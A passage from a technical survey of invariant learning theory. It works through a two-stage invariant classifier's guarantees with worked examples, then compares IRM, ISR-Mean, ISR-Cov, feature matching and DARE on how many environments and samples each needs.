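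Overparameterisation would then be necessary for robustness rather than a threat to it, but the two theorems measure different distances. Stability is the average distance over new inputs from the training distribution, whereas the normalised margin is the minimum distance over the training points, and memorisation can make the two very different. In the worked case above, the plain average of $yx$ puts the training points of environment 1 about 0.034 from the boundary and new points from the same environment only about 0.0005 from it, so about 99% of the training margin is memorised noise.

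The stability theorem also assumes that even the best available classifier makes a certain fraction of errors, for instance because some labels are wrong, whereas the best classifier in the Gaussian model of malign overfitting makes almost none. Von Berg and colleagues give no bound on error under distribution shift, and they list the malign-overfitting theorem among the negative results for that setting. A larger model may therefore resist small random or adversarial changes to an input better but still rely on the background of a photograph.

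### A barrier that giving up the fit does not remove

Invariant learning can also fail because it needs too much computing time. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which the data do identify the invariant direction but no fast algorithm is likely to find it.

The construction starts from inputs in which the label depends on one hidden direction with few non-zero coordinates. It adds a single spurious coordinate, equal to the label times a factor that differs between environments, plus noise. Two environments are enough. An exhaustive search can score every candidate direction, rewarding those that predict the label and penalising those whose covariance with the label changes between environments. This search finds the hidden direction from a number of examples polynomial in the size of the problem, but it takes exponential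 time. An algorithm that found the direction even approximately in polynomial time would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that Zhou and colleagues assume to be hard.

The result depends on that assumption. Similar problems are presumed hard because the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, is presumed hard. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the hardness of their problem follows from it. Their learner must also recover the invariant direction itself, which is more demanding than invariant classification. In the worked Gaussian case, the invariant separator built from $\bar{w}$ makes an angle of about 89 degrees with $\mu_c$ and still classifies almost perfectly, because the memorised noise in the rest of the vector barely affects how it classifies new inputs.

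Fitting the training data less closely does not help when the problem is a shortage of computing time. In the Gaussian model, the invariant learner needs little computation because it only has to estimate how to combine two averages, one from each environment, and does not constrain its margin.

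## A two-stage algorithm with a proof of invariance

The impossibility theorem does not rule out a learner that does not require a margin, and Wald and colleagues propose one. Their Algorithm 1 first reduces each environment to a single average vector, then adjusts only the weights of the two vectors. A linear classifier that memorises its training data needs a separate weight for each example, as the previous section showed. A learner with two weights can adjust little more than how much each environment counts, but in the Gaussian model that is enough for invariance.

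### The two stages

The algorithm splits each environment's examples at random into two halves. Stage 1 uses the first half of each environment and computes

$$w_e = \frac{2}{N_e}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{first half of } e} y_i x_i, \qquad e = 1, 2.$$

Multiplying each input by its label flips the negative examples, so the examples from one environment point the same way on average. Apart from noise, $w_1$ equals $\mu_c + \theta_1\mu_s$ and $w_2$ equals $\mu_c + \theta_2\mu_s$.

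Stage 2 combines them into the classifier $w = v_1w_1 + v_2w_2$ and uses the held-out second halves of the data to choose $v_1$ and $v_2$. The larger of $|v_1|$ and $|v_2|$ must be 1, which fixes the scale. The algorithm picks the pair with the highest total of $y\,(w\cdot x)$ over the held-out examples, among pairs that satisfy an invariance constraint. Various constraints could be used, but the proof uses a form of Equal Opportunity in which the positive held-out examples must have the same mean score $w\cdot x$ in both environments.

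The constraint is one linear equation in two unknowns, so its solutions form a line through the origin. Only two points on that line have the right scale, and they are opposite each other and give opposite predictions. The maximisation only determines which of the two is used, namely the one that agrees with the labels.

Equal Opportunity usually compares false negative rates, which in this model is equivalent to comparing mean scores. Mean scores have the advantage of being linear in $v_1$ and $v_2$, so stage 2 only requires solving one equation.

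The learner needs the environment label of each training example, but not the values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the noise level or the lengths of the signals. Last-layer retraining, a practical method for neural networks, is similar in that it fits most of the model on one dataset and a small final part on another.

### How equal scores cancel the spurious direction

With unlimited data the noise averages out, and the combined classifier is

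$$w = (v_1 + v_2)\,\mu_c + (v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2)\,\mu_s.$$

Equal mean scores in two different environments imply $w\cdot\mu_s = 0$, as the comparison of invariance criteria showed. Since $w\cdot\mu_s = (v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2)\,r_s^2$, the constraint forces $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 = 0$ unless the spurious signal is zero. This leaves $(v_1 + v_2)\mu_c$, which lies along the core direction.

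Two weights are just enough to cancel one spurious direction, because the single equation this requires has a non-zero solution. A second spurious direction, with its own pair of $\theta$ values, would add a second equation, and in general only $v_1 = v_2 = 0$ satisfies both.

### Why stage 2 needs other examples

To see why the algorithm splits the data, even when one environment has only 100 examples, suppose stage 2 reused the examples from stage 1. As before, take $\sigma^2 = 1/d$, so that each noise vector has length about 1, and take $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$.

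Each stage-1 example in environment $e$ contributed $2/N_e$ of itself to $w_e$. When the classifier scores that example again, the example's noise meets its own copy inside $w_e$ and adds $2v_e/N_e$ to the score. This happens to every example in the half, so it shifts the mean score by the same amount. The constraint becomes

$$\frac{2v_1}{N_1} + v_1r_s^2 = \frac{2v_2}{N_2}.$$

In the previous section's worked case, $N_1 = 800$, $N_2 = 100$ and $r_s^2$ is about 0.000017. The memorised part $2/N_1$ is 0.0025, well over a hundred times larger than $r_s^2$, so the equation is approximately $v_1/N_1 = v_2/N_2$. Its solution is $v = (1, 0.126)$, which weights each environment's average nearly in proportion to its number of examples. The result is almost exactly the average of $yx$ over the pooled data.

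So the learner would satisfy the invariance constraint exactly on its own data and return much the same classifier as if it had ignored the environments. That classifier's spurious component is about 71 times its core component, and its robust error is above one half. The constraint measures $w\cdot\mu_s$ only on fresh examples, where the memorised terms disappear because the fresh noise is nearly orthogonal to everything in $w_1$ and $w_2$.

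The learner needs the separate half of the data only to choose the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$. It could then keep those weights and recompute $w_1$ and $w_2$ from all the data. This would reduce the norm of the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ without bringing back the spurious direction, because the signals in $w_1$ and $w_2$ do not depend on which examples are used to compute them. Algorithm 1 as published does not include this step.

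### Worked values and the price of similar environments

When $\theta_1 = 1$, the condition $v_1 + v_2\theta_2 = 0$ has the solution $v = (-\theta_2, 1)$. The classifier is $w_2 - \theta_2w_1$, and the core signal that survives is $(1 - \theta_2)\mu_c$. The noise in the two averages is independent, so it never cancels, whatever the signs of the weights. Its length is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\theta_2^2}{N_1} + \frac{2}{N_2}}.$$

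The table applies these formulas to 800 examples in environment 1 and 100 in environment 2. The last column uses the signal strength at which the core term $w\cdot\mu_c/(\sigma\|w\|)$ equals 3 when $\theta_2 = 0$. The errors assume that stage 2 finds the ideal weights. Wald and colleagues do not report these figures.

| $\theta_2$ | $(v_1, v_2)$ | Core signal left | Length of noise | Robust error |
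|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.150 | below 0.0001% |
| −1/2 | (1/2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.144 | 0.0005% |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.141 | 0.13% |
| 1/2 | (−1/2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.144 | 7.0% |
| 0.9 | (−0.9, 1) | 0.1 | 0.148 | 39% |

At $\theta_2 = 0$ the algorithm discards the larger environment. Environment 2 carries the core signal without the spurious one, so its average is already invariant, and giving $w_1$ any positive weight would reintroduce $\mu_s$. The final direction therefore comes from only 50 of the 900 examples. The algorithm still needs the rest of the data to compare the environments and determine that $v_1$ should be zero.

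When the correlation is reversed, as at $\theta_2 = -1/2$, the spurious parts of the two averages point in opposite directions. The learner can cancel them by adding the averages with positive weights, which also reinforces the core parts. At $\theta_2 = -1$ the weights are equal, which is the reweighting of the smaller environment from the previous section.

At $\theta_2 = 1/2$, the spurious feature still helps in environment 2, but less. Environment 2 alone is no longer enough, because its average still contains $\mu_s/2$. To remove this term, the learner has to subtract half of $w_1$, which also removes half of the core signal.

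This gets much worse when the environments resemble each other. At $\theta_2 = 0.9$ the two averages contain nearly the same signals, so subtracting nine tenths of one from the other removes all of the spurious signal but leaves only a tenth of the core signal, with slightly more noise than before. A classifier that would have made one or two errors in a thousand now makes 39 in a hundred, even though each environment has as many examples as before and the core signal in them is just as strong. Restoring the core term to 3 would take about 110 times as many examples from each environment.

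Any weighted sum of the stage-1 examples that cancels the spurious direction shares this weakness. Its total weights in the two environments must be in the ratio of $-\theta_2$ to 1. Given those totals, the noise is shortest when the weight is spread equally within each environment, as averaging does. If a second hospital's data has nearly the same spurious correlations as the first's, it provides little information about which features are spurious.

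*Bayesian Invariance Modeling* arrives at a comparable threshold from a different direction.

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) presents a method for inferring which sets of features have the same relation to the label in every environment. When there are many environments with few examples in each, the method's estimates are biased. They still converge on the right answer if the bias stays below the "heterogeneity signal", a measure of how much the environments differ. When there are few environments, several sets of features can look invariant at once. In a synthetic test, more than one set looked invariant with two environments, but only one did after a third was added. The Gaussian model does not have this ambiguity because it has a single spurious direction.

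### The guarantee

Proposition 2 states what the algorithm achieves with finite samples. Let $N_{\min}$ be the smaller of $N_1$ and $N_2$, and suppose that $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ by more than 0.1. Choose a target error $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, Algorithm 1 returns a classifier with robust error at most $\epsilon$, provided that $N_{\min}$ and $d$ are at least of the order of $\log(1/\delta)$ and that both signals are long enough. When the spurious signal is the longer of the two, as in the impossibility theorem, the conditions on the signals amount to

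$$r_s^2 \gtrsim b, \qquad r_c^2 \gtrsim \max\{a, b, c\},$$

where

$$a = \sigma^2\,Q^{-1}(\epsilon)\sqrt{d/N_{\min}}, \qquad b = \sigma^2\sqrt{d}\,/N_{\min}, \qquad c = \sigma r_s/\sqrt{N_{\min}}.$$

Here $\gtrsim$ omits constants and factors logarithmic in $1/\delta$, and $Q^{-1}(\epsilon)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $\epsilon$.

The term $a$ makes the core signal strong enough, relative to the noise in the averages, for an error of $\epsilon$. The term $b$ allows for the mistake stage 2 makes in choosing the weights, and $c$ is the size of a chance overlap between the averaged noise and $\mu_s$.

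The spurious signal must also be long enough, because Stage 2 finds the right weights from how the spurious feature shifts the scores between environments. If the shift is too faint, noise determines the weights, and they may come out nearly opposite, in which case the core signal cancels too. This failure occurs because the algorithm imposes the constraint where it isn't needed. When $r_s^2$ falls below its limit and $r_c^2$ satisfies its own, the core signal is far stronger than the spurious one, and a plain average over the pooled data would be close to invariant anyway.

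The negative half of the impossibility theorem gives an upper bound on the squared signal lengths, a constant divided by $N$, and Proposition 2 gives lower bounds. With $\sigma^2 = 1/d$, the lower bound for $r_s^2$ is about $1/(N_{\min}\sqrt{d})$, and the main part of the lower bound for $r_c^2$ is about $Q^{-1}(\epsilon)/\sqrt{dN_{\min}}$. Both approach zero as $d$ grows, while the upper bound stays the same. Wald and colleagues therefore fix the signals, then take $d$ large enough for any $\epsilon$ they want. They also ran the algorithm on simulated data and on Waterbirds, where the parameters cannot be chosen this way.

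### How the proof controls the noise

Let $g$ be the average positive held-out example in environment 1 minus the average positive held-out example in environment 2. The core signal is in both averages and drops out, which leaves

$$g = (\theta_1 - \theta_2)\,\mu_s + \text{noise}.$$

The constraint says that $w\cdot g = 0$, or

$$v_1\,(w_1\cdot g) + v_2\,(w_2\cdot g) = 0.$$

So apart from the final choice of sign, stage 2 depends on the data only through two numbers, $w_1\cdot g$ and $w_2\cdot g$. Without noise they would be $\theta_1(\theta_1 - \theta_2)r_s^2$ and $\theta_2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)r_s^2$, and their ratio would give the ideal weights.

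The previous section found that the data cannot reveal the direction of $\mu_s$, but the learner can cancel $\mu_s$ without knowing its direction. In the worked case, with $\theta_2 = 0$ and five trillion dimensions, the vector $g$ is useless as an estimate of $\mu_s$, because its noise has length 0.21 and its signal only 0.004. But the noise in $g$ and the noise in $w_1$ come from different examples, and in so many dimensions they are almost exactly orthogonal. The inner product of the two noise terms is typically about 0.000000005, whereas the signals contribute $r_s^2$, about 0.000017, which is some 3,700 times larger. The learner can therefore find how much of $\mu_s$ each average contains, which means estimating two numbers instead of five trillion.

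The proof turns this into a guarantee with concentration bounds, which limit how far a random quantity is likely to stray from its typical value. The list of quantities is short and does not grow with the number of examples:

- The noise in $w_e$ has squared length close to $2\sigma^2d/N_e$.
- Its inner product with either signal is of the order of $\sigma r/\sqrt{N_e}$, where $r$ is the length of that signal.
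- Its inner product with the noise in $g$ is of the order of $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}/N_{\min}$ or less.

Wald and colleagues add up the probabilities that each of these bounds fails, keep the total below $\delta$, and assume in the rest of the proof that all of them hold.

Next they bound the weights. Solving the constraint gives $v_1/v_2 = -(w_2\cdot g)/(w_1\cdot g)$, and the lower limit on $r_s^2$ keeps this ratio close to $-\theta_2/\theta_1$. (The text of Lemma 7, which covers this step, sets $|v_1| = 1$, but its formula requires $|v_2| = 1$.) In the worked case, the ideal value of $v_1$ is 0 and the typical error is about 0.0008. The sum $v_1 + v_2$ stays close to its ideal value, which is at least $|\theta_1 - \theta_2|$, so the classifier keeps a definite share of the core signal.

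For the spurious component, the constraint itself supplies an exact formula. Substituting $g$ into $w\cdot g = 0$ gives

$$w\cdot\mu_s = -\frac{w\cdot(\text{noise in } g)}{\theta_1 - \theta_2}.$$

About a quarter of each environment's examples are both held out and positive, so the noise in $g$ has variance of about $\sigma^2(4/N_1 + 4/N_2)$ along any one direction. The classifier $w$ is almost independent of it. The spurious term in the error formula therefore has a typical size of

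$$\frac{|w\cdot\mu_s|}{\sigma\|w\|} \approx \frac{1}{|\theta_1 - \theta_2|}\sqrt{\frac{4}{N_1} + \frac{4}{N_2}}.$$

Neither the dimension nor the strength of either signal appears on the right-hand side. For 800 and 100 examples and a gap of 1, it equals 0.21.

The core term does depend on the dimension. At $\theta_2 = 0$ it is $r_c^2\sqrt{dN_2/2}$, which comes to 3.4 in the worked case. The robust error is $Q$ of the core term minus the spurious term, or typically $Q(3.4 - 0.2)$, about 0.07%. Allowing for unlucky draws, it stays below about 0.2% with probability 99%. To bring the algorithm's error down to one in a million at the same confidence, it would be enough to raise the dimension from five trillion to about twelve trillion. (These are calculations from the model, since the constants in Proposition 2 are not explicit.)

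Dividing by $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ also weakens the guarantee when the environments are similar. Proposition 4, the full version in the appendix, drops the assumption that the gap exceeds 0.1 and carries a factor of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta = |\theta_1 - \theta_2|$. With $\theta_1 = 1$, as the gap narrows, the spurious term grows like $1/\Delta$ and the core term shrinks in proportion to $\Delta$. At $\theta_2 = 0.9$ the typical spurious term is 2.1 instead of 0.21. A higher dimension can compensate only by raising the core term above the spurious term. More examples reduce the spurious term directly, and the 110-fold increase mentioned earlier would bring it back to about 0.2.

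### Margin and training accuracy

The paper's abstract describes the output of Algorithm 1 as "a non-interpolating classifier that is provably invariant". Whether this classifier gets any training examples wrong depends on $\theta_2$, although most readers will take "non-interpolating" to mean that it does. Wald and colleagues do not derive this dependence, but it follows from the scores of the training examples.

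Take $\theta_1 = 1$, ideal weights and a dimension so large that chance overlaps vanish. The spurious direction has cancelled, so a held-out example has only its core score,

$$y\,(w\cdot x) \approx (v_1 + v_2)\,r_c^2.$$

A stage-1 example in environment $e$ also meets its own noise inside $w_e$ and scores

$$y\,(w\cdot x) \approx (v_1 + v_2)\,r_c^2 + \frac{2v_e}{N_e}.$$

With the sample sizes and the core signal of the worked case, the scores are as follows.

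| $\theta_2$ | Environment 1, stage 1 (400 examples) | Environment 2, stage 1 (50) | Held-out, both environments (450) | Training examples correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 0.00125 | 0.02 | 0.0000003 | 900 of 900 |
| 0 | 0.0000002 | 0.02 | 0.0000002 | 900 of 900 |
| 1/2 | −0.00125 | 0.02 | 0.0000001 | 500 of 900 |
| 0.9 | −0.00225 | 0.02 | 0.00000002 | 500 of 900 |

At $\theta_2 = 0$, then, the "non-interpolating" classifier gets every training example right and lacks only a margin, like the previous section's average over environment 2 alone. Its length is about $\sqrt{2/N_2}$, and dividing the smallest score by that length gives a normalised margin of

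$$r_c^2\sqrt{\frac{N_2}{2}} \approx 0.0000015,$$

about 5,400 times below the required $\gamma = 0.0083$. This is not peculiar to the worked case. The conditions of the impossibility theorem keep $r_c^2\sqrt{N_2}$ below $\gamma/2000$, so the margin in question is always less than $\gamma/2800$.

A perfect fit at $\theta_2 = 0$ needs an even higher dimension than invariance does, because of the small error in $v_1$. If $v_1$ is slightly negative, the classifier contains a small amount of environment 1's noise with the wrong sign. This lowers the score of each stage-1 example from environment 1 by $2|v_1|/N_1$, and the example is classified correctly only if the reduction is less than $r_c^2$. At five trillion dimensions, the permitted error in $v_1$ is about 0.00009, but the typical error is 0.0008. In nearly half of all samples, the algorithm would therefore misclassify essentially all 400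 of those examples, while misclassifying fewer than one in a hundred new ones. The error in $v_1$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the probability of a perfect fit reaches about 99% at around two quadrillion dimensions.

When $\theta_2$ is clearly positive, no dimension is high enough for the classifier to fit all its training data. The algorithm has to subtract part of $w_1$, and with it part of the noise of every example that went into $w_1$, which gives each of those examples a large negative score. At $\theta_2 = 1/2$ the classifier is wrong on 400 of its 900 training examples but, in the limit of large $d$, right on practically every new one. Recomputing the averages from all the data, as suggested above, would improve the classifier further but lower its training accuracy to 11%, since it would misclassify all 800 examples from environment 1. These errors would arise because the model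 has memorised the 800 examples with the sign reversed, whereas training error usually indicates that a model has missed some pattern.

So when two hospitals share a misleading cue to different degrees, an invariant linear learner has to make some training errors, in line with the previous section's result for positive $\theta_2$. If the cue is absent from the second hospital, the learner can keep its training accuracy and give up only the margin.

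The margin in the first row of the table is tiny only because the averages excluded the held-out examples. When the cue is reversed ($\theta_2 = -1$), recomputing both averages from all 900 examples with the weights (1, 1) gives the previous section's reweighted classifier, which is both invariant and able to keep the required margin.

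## Guarantees with more environments and more spurious features

The proof for Algorithm 1 in the previous section allows for only one spurious direction. But X-rays from two hospitals may differ in scanner, exposure, patient position and the text printed in the corner, and each of these can have its own misleading link to the diagnosis. Several methods handle many spurious directions. They identify which directions of the input change between environments, remove or adjust them, and fit an ordinary classifier to the result. There are proofs of how many environments this requires, but most assume unlimited data from each one.

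### The lower bound for invariant risk minimisation

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, set out the model that most of this work uses. The label $y$ is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. Given the label, the features follow

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\; \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\; \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The $d_c$ core features in $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the $d_s$ spurious features in $z_s$ have a mean $\mu_e$ and a variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the environment $e$. The learner observes only a fixed mixture of these features, so it cannot tell in advance which directions are core. In the model of Wald and colleagues, environments differ only in the strength and sign of one spurious vector. Here the spurious vector can also point in a different direction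 in each environment.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method from 2019, searches for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment, and chooses those with the lowest average loss. Suppose there are $E$ environments and the mixture is linear. If $E > d_s$, IRM's best solution is the optimal classifier that uses only core features, except in degenerate cases. If $E \le d_s$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, its best solution relies on spurious features.

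A combination $p\cdot z_s$ of spurious features passes IRM's test if $p\cdot\mu_e$ is the same multiple of $\sigma_e^2$ in every environment. This condition gives $E$ equations in $d_s$ unknowns, which have a solution if $E \le d_s$. IRM keeps such a combination because it also lowers the training loss.

More environments may not help when the mixture is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the invariant one on almost all training data, so its IRM penalty is tiny. But in any environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a predictor produced by ordinary training.

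### An example with two spurious dimensions

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, replace IRM's difficult optimisation with a direct calculation. Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, has four steps:

1. Average the positive examples in each environment.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these $E$ averages, to find the directions in which they differ.
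3. Discard those directions and keep the $d_c$ directions in which the averages agree.
4. Project all the training data onto the remaining directions and fit an ordinary linear classifier.

The core mean is the same in every environment, so subtracting one environment's average from another's cancels it and leaves only spurious directions.

This example has one core feature and two spurious features, each with noise of variance 1. The table lists the average positive example in three training environments and one new environment. It also gives the error rates of two classifiers, calculated from the model.

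| Environment | Average positive example (core, spurious 1, spurious 2) | Error of $w = (1,1,1)$ | Error of $w = (1,0,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 0) | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| 2 | (1, 0, 2) | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 28.2% | 15.9% |
| New | (1, −2, 0) | 71.8% | 15.9% |

With environments 1 and 2 alone, the averages differ by (0, 2, −2). Discarding that direction leaves the core axis and the direction (0, 1, 1). Both environments have the same average along (0, 1, 1), so nothing in their data distinguishes it from a core feature. The best classifier on the remaining directions is (1, 1, 1), which looks perfectly invariant in training but does worse than chance in the new environment. This classifier also passes IRM's test, because here $E = d_s = 2$.

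Environment 3 differs from environment 1 by (0, 2, 0), which gives a second difference. The two differences span both spurious axes, so ISR-Mean discards both axes and returns (1, 0, 0). A third environment with average (1, 1, 1) would not have added a new direction, because that average lies halfway between the first two. Wang and colleagues therefore require that no environment's spurious mean be a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. Under this condition and with unlimited data, ISR-Mean finds the optimal invariant classifier whenever $E > d_s$, the same threshold as for IRM.

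More classes reduce the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, lets each of $k$ classes have its own spurious mean. Each environment then contributes $k$ averages, so about $d_s/k + 1$ environments are enough.

### Fewer environments from the spread of the data

Wang and colleagues' second algorithm, ISR-Cov, subtracts the covariance of the positive examples in one environment from that in another. The core features have the same variance in both environments, so they cancel, leaving only the spurious part, multiplied by $\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2$. Two environments are therefore enough to identify the whole spurious subspace, however large $d_s$ is, provided that the two variances differ.

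This works because every spurious feature changes its variance by the same amount. ISR-Cov also finds nothing in the Gaussian model of Wald and colleagues, because the noise is identical in both environments and the difference between the covariances is therefore zero.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, study a less regular case, in which the covariance of the spurious features in each environment is an arbitrary matrix plus a random one. Their algorithm divides the environments into small groups and uses one group per round. In each round it finds the largest set of directions along which the data, given the label, have the same second moments (averages of products of coordinates) in every environment in the group, and discards the other directions. Once the number of remaining directions equals the number of core features, it fits a classifier.

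The core directions always match, so every round keeps them. A large set of spurious directions is very unlikely to match by chance, and each round at least halves the number left, so removing 32 spurious dimensions takes about five rounds. Each round needs new environments because the remaining directions were selected for matching in the old ones. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the algorithm finds the optimal invariant classifier with high probability after on the order of $\log d_s$ environments. They also prove that ordinary training and IRM can still fail in this model when $E \le d_s$.

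One method here also needs only a constant number of environments, but Chen and colleagues call it "extremely brittle" because it depends on the exact form of the model. The same worry applies to ISR-Cov. Methods that need fewer environments have to assume more about how the environments differ.

### Adjusting features instead of discarding them

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, argue that removing everything that varies wastes information. Their method, DARE, rests on a model in which every environment shares the same hidden features $\epsilon$, shifts them by its own vector $b_e$, and distorts them by its own matrix $A_e$:

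$$\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + b_e, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } \beta^*\cdot\epsilon + \eta \ge 0, \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad x = A_e\epsilon.$$

The vector $\beta^*$ is the same in every environment, and $\eta$ is noise. In practice $x$ is the output of a trained network's last hidden layer. DARE first whitens each environment, rescaling its features so that their covariance becomes the identity, which undoes $A_e$. It then fits one linear classifier to all the whitened data, constrained so that an environment's mean does not affect the prediction. For a new environment, whose covariance is unknown, it uses the average of the adjustments from the training environments.

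With unlimited data and Gaussian features, DARE's solution points along the projection of $\beta^*$ onto the directions in which the environment means do not vary. DARE therefore discards information only in directions where the means vary. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no linear predictor has a lower worst-case risk than DARE's when an adversary can change the data freely in directions that already varied in training, but only to a limited extent in others.

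If the means vary within a $d_s$-dimensional subspace, DARE needs $d_s$ environments. ISR-Mean needs one more because its averages all contain the core mean, which it has to subtract. Even with fewer than $d_s$ environments, DARE's excess risk is guaranteed to shrink like $1/\sqrt{E}$ once the number of environments $E$ exceeds the "effective rank" of the variation in the means, which is small when a few directions dominate.

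| Method | What it estimates in each environment | Environments needed | For $d_s = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | whether one classifier is optimal everywhere | $d_s + 1$ | 1,001 |
| ISR-Mean | mean of the positives | $d_s + 1$ | 1,001 |
| DARE | mean and covariance | $d_s$ | 1,000 |
| Iterative Feature Matching | second moments given the label | order of $\log d_s$ | about 10 rounds of several each |
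| ISR-Cov | covariance of the positives | 2 | 2 |

### What the assumption of unlimited data hides

All the thresholds in the table assume unlimited data per environment. Theorists make this assumption to separate the effect of few environments from the effect of few examples. But with a fixed number of dimensions, unlimited data means that examples always outnumber dimensions. Because the Gaussian clouds for the two labels also overlap, no linear classifier can separate the training data, so the interpolation problem never arises.

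Given two environments, ISR-Mean discards one direction, the difference $g$ between the average positive examples in the two environments, so its classifier satisfies $w\cdot g = 0$. Algorithm 1 imposes the same equation but has only two weights to choose, while ISR-Mean fits a classifier in the remaining $d - 1$ dimensions.

In the worked case from the previous sections, where $\theta_2 = 0$, $g$ is almost entirely noise, and discarding it removes less than 0.1% of the squared length of $\mu_s$. The equation also does not prevent memorisation, because a classifier very close to the plain average of $yx$ can satisfy it on the training data with a margin of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, as with a stage 2 that reuses its stage-1 examples.

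The last step of ISR-Mean is ordinary training, which, without a penalty, leads to the largest margin available. That margin is large enough for the impossibility theorem to apply, so the robust error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 99%. (This calculation follows from the theorem but is not in either paper, and it ignores the intercept that ISR-Mean also fits.)

Whitening fails when an environment has fewer examples than dimensions, because its sample covariance then has no inverse. Whitening with the pseudoinverse, the usual substitute, makes every pair of the environment's examples exactly the same distance apart, so any information about the label in the original distances is lost.

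The published experiments are far from this regime. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 simulated examples per environment in 10 dimensions, and Chen and colleagues used 1,000 in 35 dimensions. On Waterbirds, Wang and colleagues applied their algorithms to the features of trained ResNet-50 networks, with fewer than half as many features as training images. For networks trained in the ordinary way, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.9% to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. For networks already trained to minimise the loss on the worst group, it changed little, from 90.8% to 90.4% with ISR-Mean and 91.0% with ISR-Cov.

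DARE's results are also mixed. On Office-Home, a benchmark of object images in four styles, it beat ordinary training on the same features by about three percentage points in each style. But on one of the four parts of VLCS, another benchmark, it lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 62.5%. These gains show that removing or aligning directions can help when there are few features relative to examples, but the experiments did not test the overparameterised case.

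### Guarantees for finite samples

IRM can fail even with exact knowledge of each environment's distribution, and Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that it is "extremely fragile to sampling". Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, worked out how many examples it needs. For linear regression with a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors, an approximate form of IRM comes within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the invariant predictor, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if the total number of examples exceeds

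$$\frac{16L^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},$$

where $L$ bounds the gradient of the loss. Ordinary training stays biased in this setting however much data it has.

The result cannot apply when $d > N$. Even a coarse grid with ten values per coordinate contains $10^d$ predictors, for which the bound exceeds 36$d$ examples when $L$ is at least 1. One assumption is stricter still, because it requires at least $d$ environments for a certain $d \times d$ matrix, built from one vector per environment, to have full rank. With even one example from each environment, $N$ is at least $d$.

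Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, drop that kind of assumption and accept a weaker conclusion. They draw training and test environments at random from the same distribution over changes to a linear causal system with $n$ input variables. With high probability, a set of variables that looks approximately invariant in training remains so in all but a fraction $\delta'$ of new environments. This guarantee requires on the order of $n^4/\delta'$ training environments.

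The number of examples required from each environment also grows, roughly like $n^3/\epsilon^2$. With ten variables, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the bound's unspecified constants set to 1, that is about three million examples per environment. If the changes only ever fix the values of the same $k$ variables, the required number of environments drops to the order of $k^4/\delta'$, but the number of examples still grows like $n^3$. In their experiment, Parulekar and colleagues drew 200,000 examples per environment from a system with seven variables.

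Recent work has mostly continued to state guarantees in terms of the number of environments. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) characterises the number of randomly drawn environments a learner needs by a new quantity closely related to the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model's flexibility. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a bound of order $d/\epsilon^2$ environments for linear predictors. Again, this many environments would already contain more than $d$ examples.

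*Anchor PCA* (2026) proves that its method retains every direction shared by the leading principal subspaces of all environments. The theorem takes those subspaces as given. When $d \ge 2k$, two $k$-dimensional subspaces estimated from separate noisy samples almost never share a direction, even if the true subspaces do, so the guarantee would hold for the estimates only because there is no shared direction to retain.

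*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) comes closest to the overparameterised case. Its learner must use five environments to find which of 1,000 input variables directly cause the label. The theory predicts poor results until the estimation error falls below the gap between invariant and non-invariant sets of variables. In simulations, the method found the exact set in none of eight runs with a sample size of 250 and in about three of eight with 2,000. The task is also easier than the Gaussian model in one respect, because each spurious feature is a separate variable instead of an unknown direction across all the variables.

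Among these results, only the guarantee for Algorithm 1 covers invariant classification with $d > N$ in the Gaussian model, and it allows only one spurious direction. The equations suggest a way to extend it. With $d_s + 1$ environments, a learner could average $yx$ in each one, take a weighted sum of the averages, and use held-out data to require equal mean scores in every environment. If the environments satisfy the condition for ISR-Mean, the only solution, up to scale, cancels every spurious direction and keeps part of the core signal. In the example above, this solution puts all the weight on environment 3.

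Like Algorithm 1, such a learner would not need to find the spurious directions. With 32 spurious directions, its weights would depend on only 1,056 inner products between averages and differences of averages, whatever the dimension. Wald and colleagues do not analyse this version, and a proof would have to bound how errors in those inner products affect the weights.

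## Invariance penalties on models that fit their training data

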